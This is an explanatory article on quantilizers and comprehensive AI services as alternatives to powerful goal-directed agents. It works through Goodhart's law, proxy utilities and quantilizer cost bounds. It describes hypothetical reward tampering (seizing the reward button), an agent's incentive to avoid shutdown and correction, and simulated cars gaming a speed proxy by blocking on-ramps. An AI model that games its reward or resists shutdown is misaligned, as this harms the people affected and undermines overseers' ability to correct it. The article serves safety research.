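# Quantilizers and comprehensive AI services: two proposals for avoiding powerful goal-directed agents

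## Why powerful goal-directed agents are feared, and two ways to avoid them

Quantilizers and comprehensive AI services are two proposals for getting useful work out of very capable AI systems without building a powerful agent that pursues a goal of its own. A quantilizer is a decision rule that picks at random among the better-scoring actions in some trusted range of behaviour, whereas a conventional agent would pick the best-scoring action. Jessica Taylor introduced it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) models advanced AI as a large collection of systems, each with a limited task, that together can do whatever a general-purpose agent could. Eric Drexler described it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University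 of Oxford.

Both proposals respond to the worry that a sufficiently skilled agent could do great harm while pursuing a goal that leaves out something people care about. Writers on AI risk have often pictured advanced AI as a unified agent, meaning one system that pursues its own goal across many tasks and over long periods. The argument that such an agent would be dangerous rests on a few ideas from decision theory and economics.

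### Maximisers and proxy utilities

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better ones. A maximiser is a system that always takes the action with the highest expected score under its utility function. If A is the set of available actions and U(a) is the utility that results from action a, the maximiser takes

$$a^* = \underset{a \in A}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

where "arg max" means the action that achieves the highest value, as opposed to the value itself. Most optimisation is some variant on this, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out: there is a space of options, a function that scores them, and a search for an option with a high score. The purest theoretical specimen is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI weighs every computable environment that fits its observations, with more weight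 on the simpler ones, and takes the action that leads to the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it, but it shows what full-strength maximising would amount to.

Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so they give the system a proxy utility function, U, that only approximates what they want. Taylor's example is a maximiser tasked with winning money on the stock market, which would not avoid causing a market crash because U does not register one. More generally, she writes in her abstract, which appears in MIRI's announcement *New paper*, that unintended solutions arise when the utility function does not quantify everything the operators care about.

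The crash is an unmodelled cost, a harm that the proxy utility U leaves out. If c(a) is the unmodelled cost of an action a, then the action's true value is U(a) − c(a), but the maximiser ranks actions by U(a) alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary portfolio earns $5 million and hurts nobody, while a scheme to bet on a crash and then cause it earns $500 million and costs everyone else $50 billion. The maximiser chooses the scheme, without malice, because it earns more, even though its true value is −$49.5 billion, compared with $5 million for the portfolio. A less capable trading program would be safer here, since it would probably never find the scheme.

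The obvious repair, adding a penalty for crashing the market, addresses only the one harm the designers thought of. In another example, from MIRI, a system with the goal of curing cancer lowers cancer rates by making some other terminal illness more common, so that patients die of that first. Designers could easily patch this once somebody pointed it out, but they would need to anticipate every such route before a capable search found it.

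### Goodhart's law

A proxy that tracks the true goal closely on ordinary actions may not be good enough, because selecting hard on a proxy favours the cases where it is wrong. This is Goodhart's law, commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

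Demski and Garrabrant, following earlier work by David Manheim and Garrabrant, divide Goodhart's law into several types by mechanism. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, which occurs whenever proxy and goal correlate imperfectly. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get a better team than one who drafts at random, but the players will typically be less exceptional in skill than in height. If height and skill have a correlation of 0.5, for example, players three standard deviations above average in height will typically be only one and a half above average in skill.

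Better statistics can remove this kind of disappointment, and can sometimes improve the choice as well. Demski and Garrabrant imagine true values that cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and measurements that are always 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. Given two options measured at 10.2 and −8.5, a naive maximiser picks the first. An agent that knows how the noise behaves can infer that the true values are almost certainly 0.2 and 1.5, so it picks the second.

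In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so increasing the proxy does not advance the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.

Extremal Goodhart matters most for what follows. It occurs when the search moves outside the range in which the proxy correlated with the goal, into a region where the correlation no longer holds. The proxy may look flawless under weak optimisation, and can then fail with little or no warning as the search gets stronger. The stock-market trader is an example. Ordinary trades do not crash markets, so a record of them would not reveal that profit is a bad way to judge schemes that do.

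An agent may also tamper with its reward. Suppose AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button whenever they like what it has done. Among ordinary actions, those the programmers like earn more presses, but of all possible actions, seizing the button earns the most. Researchers call this wireheading. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that it may be an instance of extremal Goodhart, with typical actions in a harmless cluster and the highest-scoring ones in a cluster of tampering and manipulation.

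A proxy can also fail through adversarial Goodhart, in which other agents deliberately exploit it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this can happen even when a system searches alone, because a large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that implement adversarial strategies, and a strong search can find them even if nobody put them there.

In principle, the statistical remedy for the regressional case also works for the extremal one, which is to estimate how likely the proxy is to be wrong in each region and discount accordingly. But the estimate must hold up for proposals that a search has optimised to look good by that estimate. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any prior could be trusted under such conditions, and they think human judgement would fail in the same way. If they are right, even a perfect copy of human judgement inside the machine would not be enough, which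 makes it attractive to limit the search as well as improve the score. They introduce quantilizers here as a way to "optimize this some, but don't optimize too much".

How much damage hard selection does depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Each score is the true value plus an error, so a very high score requires a very high true value, a very large error, or some of both. The top-scoring option is probably good if huge errors are much rarer than huge true values, but its score probably comes from a large error if huge errors are comparatively common. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the distribution of gaps between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form,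 in which it is harmful.

So Goodhart's law holds only under some conditions, and a proxy with thin-tailed errors can stay useful under heavy optimization. It is hard to know in advance whether a proxy's errors are thin-tailed, because the evidence lies in rare cases. Taylor's trader clearly has a proxy with heavy-tailed errors, since nearly all trades have little unmodelled cost but a few have a ruinous amount.

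### Instrumental subgoals

Another argument for fearing powerful agents is that some of their unmodelled costs are predictable whatever their goals are. Instrumental subgoals are aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any long-term goal. A trading system, for example, makes more money with more capital and computing power, and none after it is switched off. If it plans far enough ahead, its goal of making money gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, even if its designers never programmed it to do so.

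The proxy problem is worse when an agent has a reason to avoid interruption. People normally fix a badly chosen target when they see the results, but such an agent also has a reason to prevent that correction, so an error that would be a nuisance in ordinary software could become permanent.

The best-known version of the thesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which he called instrumental convergence. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence places almost no restriction on what its final goal could be, so greater intelligence would not by itself bring better aims. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he gave convergence as a reason to expect that building a machine superintelligence would by default lead to existential catastrophe.

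It is disputed whether the thesis supports so much. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine which choices an agent would rationally favour if its basic desires were selected at random. He found biases, including one towards choices that leave less up to chance and one towards preserving the agent's present desires. The second is on Bostrom's list. He did not find that such an agent would be more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources.

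A fair reply is that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later, and a model can test that only if it includes actions like gathering resources for later use. Random desires are also an odd stand-in for the goals developers would choose. Gallow's result weakens the claim that convergence follows from rationality alone, but it offers little reassurance about an agent with an open-ended goal such as making money, for which capital and continued operation are useful.

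Drexler grants that a wide range of goals would lead to instrumental subgoals, but denies that all goals would. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then a very high level can serve a small, bounded goal, which gives an agent little reason to accumulate anything.

### Satisficing

An older idea for taming a maximiser is to have it stop at good enough. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", for the strategy of searching through the alternatives until one meets a threshold of acceptability. In symbols, a satisficer with threshold t accepts any action for which

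$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)] \ge t$$

Simon was describing people. He argued, as Byron summarises in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, that in typical situations the classic rules of rational choice demand skills of calculation and cognition that no human being possesses. The motive in AI safety is instead to avoid danger. A machine might be able to come far closer to maximising than a person can, and its designers might prefer that it did not.

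The threshold is a weak safeguard because it determines which actions are acceptable but not which of them the system will take. With a threshold of $4 million, the ordinary portfolio and the engineered crash are both acceptable. If any action meets the threshold, whatever a maximiser would do meets it too. A satisficer may also reach its threshold by building a maximiser, an objection that MIRI calls obvious, since maximising can be a very effective way to satisfice.

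Satisficing doesn't measure how strange an action is. Taylor's proposal does, using a probability distribution over actions, which might for example weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it. The engineered crash scores well, but a human trader would very rarely cause one, so a system that samples from the better human-like actions would seldom choose it. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The drawback is that much of the benefit of a superhuman planner would also come from extraordinary strategies.

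### Where the two proposals came from

Taylor's paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", was part of the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop at AAAI-16, the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The workshop also included "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", an attempt to state the argument about subgoals mathematically. Taylor also worked out parts of her idea in public forum posts. One from September 2015 presented quantilizers as the best choice under a cautious assumption about costs, and another from January 2016 presented them as a way around Goodhart's law.

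A quantilizer restricts how hard a system optimises its proxy utility, but it can still be an agent with a utility function and a wide choice of actions. *Quantilization*, a topic page on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the LessWrong forum, describes it as more a theoretical tool for exploring ways around these problems than a design that engineers could build.

Drexler wrote his report as a series of Google Docs, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, and circulated them between December 2016 and November 2018. The published version keeps that form, with forty loosely connected sections and terminology that he made only a modest effort to make consistent. It appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, so it predates nearly all experience with large language models. Drexler writes in the preface that he was prompted by a growing gap between theories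 that equated advanced AI with powerful agents and the AI that developers were producing, which was an expanding set of capabilities in which agency was optional.

CAIS restricts what each system is for but places no comparable limit on how hard it optimises. Here Drexler disagrees with the reasoning behind quantilizers. He argues that strong optimisation for a bounded task can itself be a constraint, because it removes whatever isn't needed for the task. In his view, the danger comes from giving a powerful optimiser a broad goal in the world, whereas strong optimisation for a narrow task mostly just improves performance on that task.

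Drexler's claim also differs in kind from Taylor's. Taylor proposes how a system should choose, and her mathematics holds whether or not anyone builds such a system. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, presented at a workshop in Puerto Rico in January 2019, Drexler (2019) labelled his model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive part is a forecast that automating AI research task by task leads to general capability without a unified agent at the centre, and the behaviour of AI developers can prove it wrong. The prescriptive part is advice to keep building AI that way, which could remain good advice even if developers ignored it.

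## How a quantilizer chooses, and what its guarantee says

Like a maximiser, a quantilizer has a proxy utility. It also has a base distribution, a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as those of a careful human trader. The designers choose a number q between 0 and 1, and the quantilizer samples an action from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy utility.

### The rule, step by step

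To make a decision, a quantilizer does the following:

1. List the available actions with their base probabilities.
2. Sort them by expected proxy utility, best first.
3. Go down the list adding up base probabilities until they reach q, and discard everything below that point.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to base probability.

Here is the rule applied to an expanded version of the stock-market example, with invented numbers and q = 0.1.

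| Action | Profit (proxy utility) | Base probability | Probability at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer a market crash | $500 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Make one concentrated bet | $20 million | 4.9999% | 49.999% |
| Buy a hedged portfolio | $8 million | 15% | 50% |
| Buy an ordinary portfolio | $5 million | 50% | 0 |
| Hold cash | $0 | 30% | 0 |

The crash and the concentrated bet together make up 5% of the base distribution, so the other 5% of the top 10% comes from the hedged portfolio. The quantilizer then multiplies each retained share of probability by ten so that the total is 100%. Expected profit rises from about $4.7 million under the base distribution to about $14 million. The quantilizer can still choose the crash, since it has the highest score, but its probability only rises from one in a million to one in 100,000.

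q is a share of base probability, not of the number of actions, so a thousand exotic schemes can take up less of the top 10% than one common trade. Having a thousand near-identical versions of a dangerous scheme also doesn't make the scheme more likely to be chosen, as long as the versions divide its small base probability between them.

The hedged portfolio shows that an action can straddle the cut-off. Several actions can also tie there. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a definition that covers both cases. Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a, and U(a) for its expected proxy utility. Let M be the lowest score such that actions scoring above M have a total base probability of at most q, and call that total T. The quantilizer then chooses action a with probability

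$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\gamma(a)}{q} & \text{if } U(a) > M \\[2ex] \dfrac{\gamma(a)}{q}\cdot\dfrac{q - T}{\gamma(U = M)} & \text{if } U(a) = M \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } U(a) < M \end{cases}$$

where γ(U = M) is the total base probability of the actions that score exactly M. The middle line hands out whatever room is left, in proportion to base probability. In the table, it gives the hedged portfolio (0.15/0.1) × (0.05/0.15) = 0.5. Other definitions put tied actions in an arbitrary order, which changes neither the expected proxy utility nor the guarantee below.

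At q = 1 the system discards nothing and imitates the base distribution. At q = 0.5 it picks a random action from the better half. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser that considers only actions with some base probability, as Carey (2019) makes explicit in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. No value of q will make the quantilizer choose an action with zero base probability.

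A real system could rarely list every action, so it could instead draw many samples from the base distribution, score them, and pick at random among the best-scoring fraction. A small q requires many samples, because it takes about 1/q draws on average to find a single action in the top fraction q.

### The bound on expected cost

The guarantee rests on the fact that a quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Actions above the cut-off become exactly 1/q times as likely, those at the cut-off at most that, and those below it drop to zero. In symbols,

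$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Now let c(a) be the unmodelled cost of action a, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost. In MIRI's summary of Taylor's result, a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The multiplication is valid only because c(a) is not negative. If hidden effects could also be beneficial, the inequality might fail.

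The derivation uses no knowledge of c, so the designers don't need to list the possible harms, estimate them, or know which actions cause them. The bound holds for every non-negative cost function, including one that an adversary picked after seeing the proxy utility.

The bound also limits the probability of any particular kind of event, such as a disaster, because c(a) can be the probability that action a leads to it. If the base distribution leads to the disaster with probability one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer leads to it with probability at most one in 10,000, whatever proxy utility it uses.

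However, this bound is relative to the base distribution. If the base distribution is expected to do a lot of damage, ten times as much may be unacceptable, and the theorem gives no estimate of the base's damage. The bound also limits only the average damage, so the quantilizer may still draw the worst action on its list. And it applies to a single choice; over a series of separate choices, the factors can multiply.

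### An example with a thousand actions

Suppose there are 1,000 actions, all equally likely under the base distribution. The action with the highest proxy utility has an unmodelled cost of 1,000, and the other 999 have none.

Sampling from the base distribution selects the costly action with probability 1/1,000, so the expected cost is 1. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the best 100 actions, so it selects the costly one with probability 1/100, and the expected cost is 10. A 0.01-quantilizer samples from the best 10, which raises the expected cost to 100. The maximiser always selects the costly action, so its expected cost is 1,000.

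The two quantilizers here reach their limits of 10 and 100 times the base's cost because the example puts all of the cost on the top-ranked action. If the costly action ranked 500th instead, both would discard it and have an expected cost of zero. If every action cost 1, every rule would have an expected cost of 1. The bound is therefore a worst case, but a realistic one when selection is strong, since Goodhart's law is the tendency of high scores to go with large errors.

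Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will very likely get a good apple without inspecting any. Similarly, the designers of a quantilizer can trust a class of actions without trusting any individual action. Optimising as hard as possible could amount to picking the rotten one.

To see what the extra cost buys, suppose also that proxy utility runs from 1 for the worst action to 1,000 for the best.

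| Rule | Expected proxy utility | Expected cost | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| q = 0.1 | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| q = 0.045 | 978 | 22.2 | 955.8 |
| q = 0.01 | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximiser | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Mild selection provides most of the benefit. Going from the base distribution to q = 0.1 adds 450 points of proxy utility and 9 points of cost, while going on to q = 0.01 adds another 45 points of proxy utility and 90 points of cost. The maximiser does the least good, despite having the highest score in the table.

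### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Many other rules would also be milder than a maximiser. Taylor's optimality theorem shows that, if the designers know only that the base distribution has a bounded expected cost, a quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility of all rules with the same worst-case expected cost.

The proof has two parts, and the first works out the worst case for an arbitrary rule. Say the designers know that the base distribution's expected cost is at most k, but have no idea which actions carry it. Some rule chooses action a with probability p(a). Look for the action whose probability the rule has raised the most relative to the base, and call that ratio t:

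$$t = \max_a \frac{p(a)}{\gamma(a)}$$

An adversary would put all of the cost on that action. The cost there can be as high as k/γ(a), because the base distribution takes the action with probability γ(a) and would still have an expected cost of k. The rule takes the action t times as often, so its expected cost is tk. No other action has a higher ratio, so the worst-case expected cost of any rule is exactly tk. To keep this to at most k/q, a rule must not make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does.

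A quantilizer maximizes expected proxy utility under that cap. Each action can receive a probability of at most γ(a)/q, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The quantilizer gives the top-ranked action as much probability as the cap permits, then the next, and so on until the total reaches 1. Any other allocation gives some probability to a lower-ranked action while a higher-ranked one is still below its cap. Moving that probability to the higher-ranked action would raise the expected proxy utility or leave it unchanged.

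With the thousand actions, a rule could take the top action 5% of the time and otherwise sample evenly from the rest of the best 100. The top action would then be 50 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the rule's worst-case expected cost would be 50, compared with 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer, which samples evenly from the same 100 actions. A 0.02-quantilizer also has a worst case of 50, but it gets more proxy utility than the rule because it samples only from the best 20 actions.

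Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* considers rules that try to balance imitation and optimisation, such as picking the action with the highest weighted sum of proxy utility and human-likeness. A system following this rule will usually settle on one action and take it every time. If that action had a base probability of one in a million, the rule has made it a million times more likely. With a continuous range of actions, such as the precise angles of a robot's joints, any single action can have a base probability of zero, and then the possible loss has no limit. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore depends on choosing randomly among many actions, and not only on preferring familiar ones.

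The theorem gives no reason to avoid weighted sums when designers know more about the costs. If they know that crashing the market is terrible, they should rule it out, and the result will be better than a quantilizer without this knowledge would achieve. The theorem's worst case is also very pessimistic, because it assumes that an adversary who knows the rule chooses the cost function, and few real cost functions arise that way.

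A similar argument explains why a quantilizer keeps the very top of its distribution. In a 2023 forum question listed on GreaterWrong, Alex Altair asked why quantilizers do not cut off the top as well, which seems sensible if the highest scores are the most suspect. If the quantilizer in the example discarded the top 10 actions and sampled from the next 100, an adversary who knew this would put the cost on one of those 100. The worst case would still be 10, and the proxy utility would be lower. Trimming the top makes sense only for designers who have a reason to believe that hidden costs rise steeply there. Extremal Goodhart suggests that they often would have one. The optimality theorem does not account for this belief, so it does not show that a plain quantilizer is the best choice for someone who holds it.

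### How to choose q

Designers who know how much expected cost they can accept can work backwards from the bound. Demski and Garrabrant do this in terms of error, where the proxy overestimates the true value by at most some known amount on average under the trusted distribution. In the notation used here, if the base distribution's expected cost is at most k and the acceptable risk is r, then

$$q = \frac{k}{r}$$

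With the thousand actions, where k is 1, designers who could accept an expected cost of 20 would set q to 0.05.

If proxy utility and cost are in the same units, the designers can instead look for the q with the highest guaranteed true value. Carey sets this out by splitting a system's real performance into an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they didn't. When the implicit part can only be a loss, and the demonstrations have an expected loss of at most k, the guarantee is

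$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U - c] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

Decreasing q raises the first term on the right but also the amount subtracted from it. For the thousand actions, the average score of the top fraction q is 1,000.5 − 500q, so the guarantee is 1,000.5 − 500q − 1/q. This is highest when q is about 0.045, as in the table. The designers could calculate this value of q without knowing which action was harmful.

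According to the optimality theorem, the rule with the best guarantee of this kind is a quantilizer for some q. Carey credits the researcher Vanessa Kosoy with observing that varying q traces out the whole frontier between proxy utility and guaranteed cost, where designers cannot improve one without worsening the other. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to a standard model of sequential decisions. It starts from the same assumption of an unknown non-negative cost, scaled so that its expected value under the base distribution is at most 1.

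The right q depends heavily on how proxy utility is spread over the base distribution. If all actions score about the same, the system should imitate the base distribution, since selection would add risk without improving the score. If k is zero, the system can optimise freely among actions with nonzero base probability, because none of them can have a hidden cost. If k is above zero, the subtracted term k/q grows without limit as q shrinks, so full optimisation would be worthwhile only if proxy utility grew even faster, a case Carey dismisses as pathological.

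Quantilization is most useful in between, when some actions that people take fairly often do much better than average, like the concentrated bet in the trading example. At q = 0.05, the system makes that bet almost every time and has an expected profit of about $20 million. It also has a small chance of causing a crash, which would cost everyone else $50 billion, so its expected cost to others is $1 million. At q = 0.001, expected profit rises only slightly, to about $20.5 million, but expected cost rises to $50 million. In a market without such a bet, where only crashes did much better than the ordinary portfolio, quantilizing would achieve very little.

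All of this requires an estimate of k. Carey argues that k could be small because a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make. For example, a person who never thinks to write "don't crash the market" also very rarely crashes it. This is plausible for frequent mistakes, but k can depend almost entirely on rare ones. Suppose designers have records of 1,000 trading decisions, none of which caused a crash. At a 95% confidence level, the records are compatible with a crash probability of up to about 3 in 1,000. At $50 billion per crash, k could be as high as $150 million per decision, whereas the trading example assumed $50,000.

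If the designers underestimate k, the guaranteed limit on expected cost will be too low by the same factor. Suppose the base distribution of the thousand actions had an expected cost of 100, but the designers chose q = 0.045 believing it was 1. The worst-case expected cost would be about 2,220, more than twice the expected proxy utility. The right choice would have been a q of about 0.45, which optimizes much less strongly and guarantees a value of about 553, compared with 400.5 for plain imitation. If no value of q guarantees more than the designers would get by leaving the system switched off, the cautious choice is not to run it.

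Demski and Garrabrant also worry about how people would use q. Lowering it seems to improve performance, while the risk grows unnoticed until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the example with a thousand actions, a 0.01-quantilizer has a higher proxy score than a 0.1-quantilizer and still avoids the costly action nine times in ten, so an operator who tried both a few times could easily conclude that the more aggressive setting was better.

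Ideally, the system would find a safe setting for itself. Tom Everitt and colleagues studied a related quantilising agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). The agent's designers must set its threshold, and the paper leaves open when an agent could adapt the threshold as it interacts with its environment. An agent needs some feedback about hidden costs to adapt in the right direction, but a quantilizer is meant for cases where the feedback omits those costs.

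### Targeted impact

An ordinary quantilizer limits its benefits along with its harms. It is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to choose a brilliant and harmless trade, because it can't distinguish that trade from a ruinous one. Taylor's paper suggests a variant called "targeted-impact" quantilization, which might loosen this limit. As MIRI describes it, the designers specify a restricted domain in which the system must have low impact, without requiring low impact overall. They hope to gain much of the benefit of maximising without a proportional increase in harm.

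For a trading system, the protected domain might include the state of the wider market but not the system's own account balance. One way to make the idea precise is to apply the cap of 1/q to effects in the protected domain instead of to actions. Suppose human traders cause a 10% fall in prices once in a million decisions. The system could cause such a fall at most 1/q times as often, but it could use any strategy to cause or avoid one, including strategies no human would think of. By the same derivation as before, the original bound would still hold for any cost function that depends only on the state of the market. The system could still make far more profit than a human could.

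However, this variant's bound no longer covers harm outside the protected domain, so it would not limit the harm from a strategy that defrauded pensioners but left market prices alone. The designers would also need a model that predicts the market effects of strategies nobody has tried, and a strong search could exploit errors in that model as it would errors in any other proxy. They would have to decide in advance where harm might occur, which is some of the work that quantilization was supposed to avoid. That is still easier than listing the harms themselves, and the variant may be worth the loss in coverage for a task with a narrow intended effect.

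## Which kinds of unforeseen harm the guarantee covers

The bound on a quantilizer's expected cost holds only if no action has a negative unmodelled cost, meaning a net benefit that the proxy utility leaves out. But designers can omit benefits as easily as harms, and a system that discards low-scoring actions may discard hidden benefits with them. Carey (2019) worked out how much of the guarantee remains when unmodelled costs can be negative.

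In his split of an action's true performance into proxy utility and implicit reward,

$$U^*(a) = U(a) + I(a)$$

an unmodelled cost is a negative implicit reward, and a hidden benefit is a positive one. The base distribution comes from people demonstrating the task. Carey calls their demonstrations k-adequate if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[I(a)] \ge -k$$

which means that the demonstrators lose at most k on average through things the proxy misses. The condition concerns only the average. Demonstrators may occasionally do something terrible, and a large hidden benefit elsewhere can balance it out.

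A rule's guarantee is its performance under the k-adequate implicit reward that is worst for it. How good or bad the hidden effects can get determines which rule has the best guarantee.

### Hidden benefits with a ceiling

Suppose a removal firm's robot scores a point for every item of furniture it delivers. At best, the furniture arrives intact, so the hidden effects are all harms, from scratched paint to a crushed foot. I(a) is therefore never above zero. Taylor analysed this case, in which a quantilizer has the best guarantee.

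Carey shows that this remains true if I(a) can be positive but never exceeds some ceiling b. To see why, count the gap between an action's implicit reward and the ceiling, b − I(a), as its cost. This cost is never negative, and its average under the base distribution is at most k + b, so the 1/q bound applies to it. Converting back gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k + (1-q)\,b}{q}$$

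It therefore doesn't matter whether one calls something a hidden benefit or an averted harm. A driver who checks the brakes before setting off scores no points for it, but the check can achieve at most a safe journey. Because the benefit has this upper limit, the bound still covers a system that checks the brakes less often than people do.

A high ceiling on hidden benefits weakens the guarantee considerably. Take the thousand equally likely actions from the previous section, with proxy utilities from 1 to 1,000 and k = 1. Without hidden benefits, the best q was about 0.045, which guaranteed a true value of about 956. If hidden benefits can reach 100, the best q is about 0.45 and the guarantee falls to 651. If they can reach 499, the best q is 1, which is imitation. Quantilizing improves the guarantee only while the possible hidden benefits are small compared with the differences in proxy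 utility.

### Limited losses and unlimited benefits

Suppose a system picks holiday reading by star rating. The worst it can do is waste the price of a book and a few evenings, so the hidden losses are at most L. The hidden benefits have no limit, because a book occasionally changes someone's life and star ratings don't measure that.

Here either maximising or imitating gives the best guarantee. A maximiser is guaranteed its top score minus L, and an imitator is guaranteed the demonstrators' average score minus k. In the thousand-action example with L = 200, these guarantees are 800 and 499.5 respectively. A 0.1-quantilizer averages 950.5 but can lose the full 200, so its guarantee is only 750.5.

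To inflict that loss, an adversary would give every action a hidden loss of 200, except for one low-scoring action with a hidden benefit of 198,800. The demonstrations still lose only 1 on average, because the demonstrators take that one action once in a thousand times. The quantilizer has discarded it, so it loses 200 whatever it does and might as well choose the highest-scoring action. If L were 600, the maximiser's guarantee would fall to 400 and imitation would be the better choice.

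Carey overstates this result in his theorem. He claims that, for any rule, some k-adequate implicit reward limits performance to the smaller of the maximiser's guarantee and the imitator's. This can't be true when the two guarantees differ, because the rule with the larger guarantee would then fall short of it. He does prove that no rule can have a guarantee above the larger of the two, which is enough for his conclusion.

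### No limit in either direction

A teacher whose lessons are scored by test results can do good and harm that the tests don't measure, and neither has an obvious limit. For example, a digression may lead one pupil to a career, and a harsh remark may put another off school permanently. Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee in such a case.

Any other rule must take some actions more often than the demonstrators do and others less often. An adversary can put a huge loss on an action the rule takes more often and a balancing benefit on one it takes less often. Suppose one of the 100 actions that a 0.1-quantilizer keeps has a hidden loss of a million, and one of the 900 it discards has a hidden benefit of a million. These cancel out under the base distribution, so the demonstrations are adequate with k = 0. But the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is 10,000, and the adversary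 can make it arbitrarily large by raising both figures.

The table gives the guaranteed true value of each rule in the thousand-action example, with k = 1.

| Possible hidden effects | Imitate | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only, of any size | 499.5 | 940.5 | 0 |
| Losses up to 200, benefits of any size | 499.5 | 750.5 | 800 |
| Losses and benefits of any size | 499.5 | none | none |

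The adversary in these proofs assigns the hidden benefits to exactly the actions the quantilizer will not choose. This is less contrived than it sounds, because people often have good reasons for doing things that score badly. If a teacher keeps digressing even though it lowers test marks, the digressions probably have some value that the marks don't measure. Hidden benefits would then tend to come from low-scoring actions, and a quantilizer would tend to lose them.

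On the other hand, lost benefits are often easier to repair than new harms. If the school notices that digressions have disappeared, it can switch the system off and change the score. It can't restore benefits it never knew about, but losing those may be tolerable. The case for quantilizing is therefore strongest for tasks like moving furniture, where people understand well what a good outcome is and mistakes can only make things worse.

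### Assuming that the proxy correlates with the true goal

Researchers have since found a guarantee for the two-sided case by making a different assumption. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, suppose that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, under the base distribution. For a single decision, their theorem is

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

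Each Δ is the system's improvement over imitation, measured in standard deviations under the base distribution. χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how much the system's distribution over actions differs from the base distribution. It is the average, over the system's own choices, of how many times as likely each action is as under the base distribution, minus 1. For a quantilizer it is at most 1/q − 1, since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

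In the thousand-action example, a quantilizer that samples from the better half (q = 0.5) is sure to improve on imitation if the correlation r is above 0.5. At q = 0.1, r must be above about 0.85, and at q = 0.01, above about 0.985. Stronger selection therefore needs a much better proxy to guarantee an improvement, but the hidden effects can be good or bad.

This assumption can fail when Taylor's holds. In the stock-market example, a one-in-a-million crash that costs everyone else $50 billion outweighs all the ordinary variation in profit. The correlation between profit and true value is then slightly below zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee, while the 1/q bound still applies. The designers probably wouldn't notice the problem, because the correlation would be perfect in a record of 1,000 trades without a crash.

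Laidlaw and colleagues also trained learners with a penalty for moving away from a base policy, in five simulated environments. In one, self-driving cars shared a motorway with human drivers, and the proxy was average speed. Without the penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could flow freely. The true reward, based on total commuting time, was about 25 times worse than under human-like driving. With the penalty, the loss was about half that of human-like driving. However, that result is for whichever of several penalty strengths scored best on the true reward, which real designers wouldn't have.

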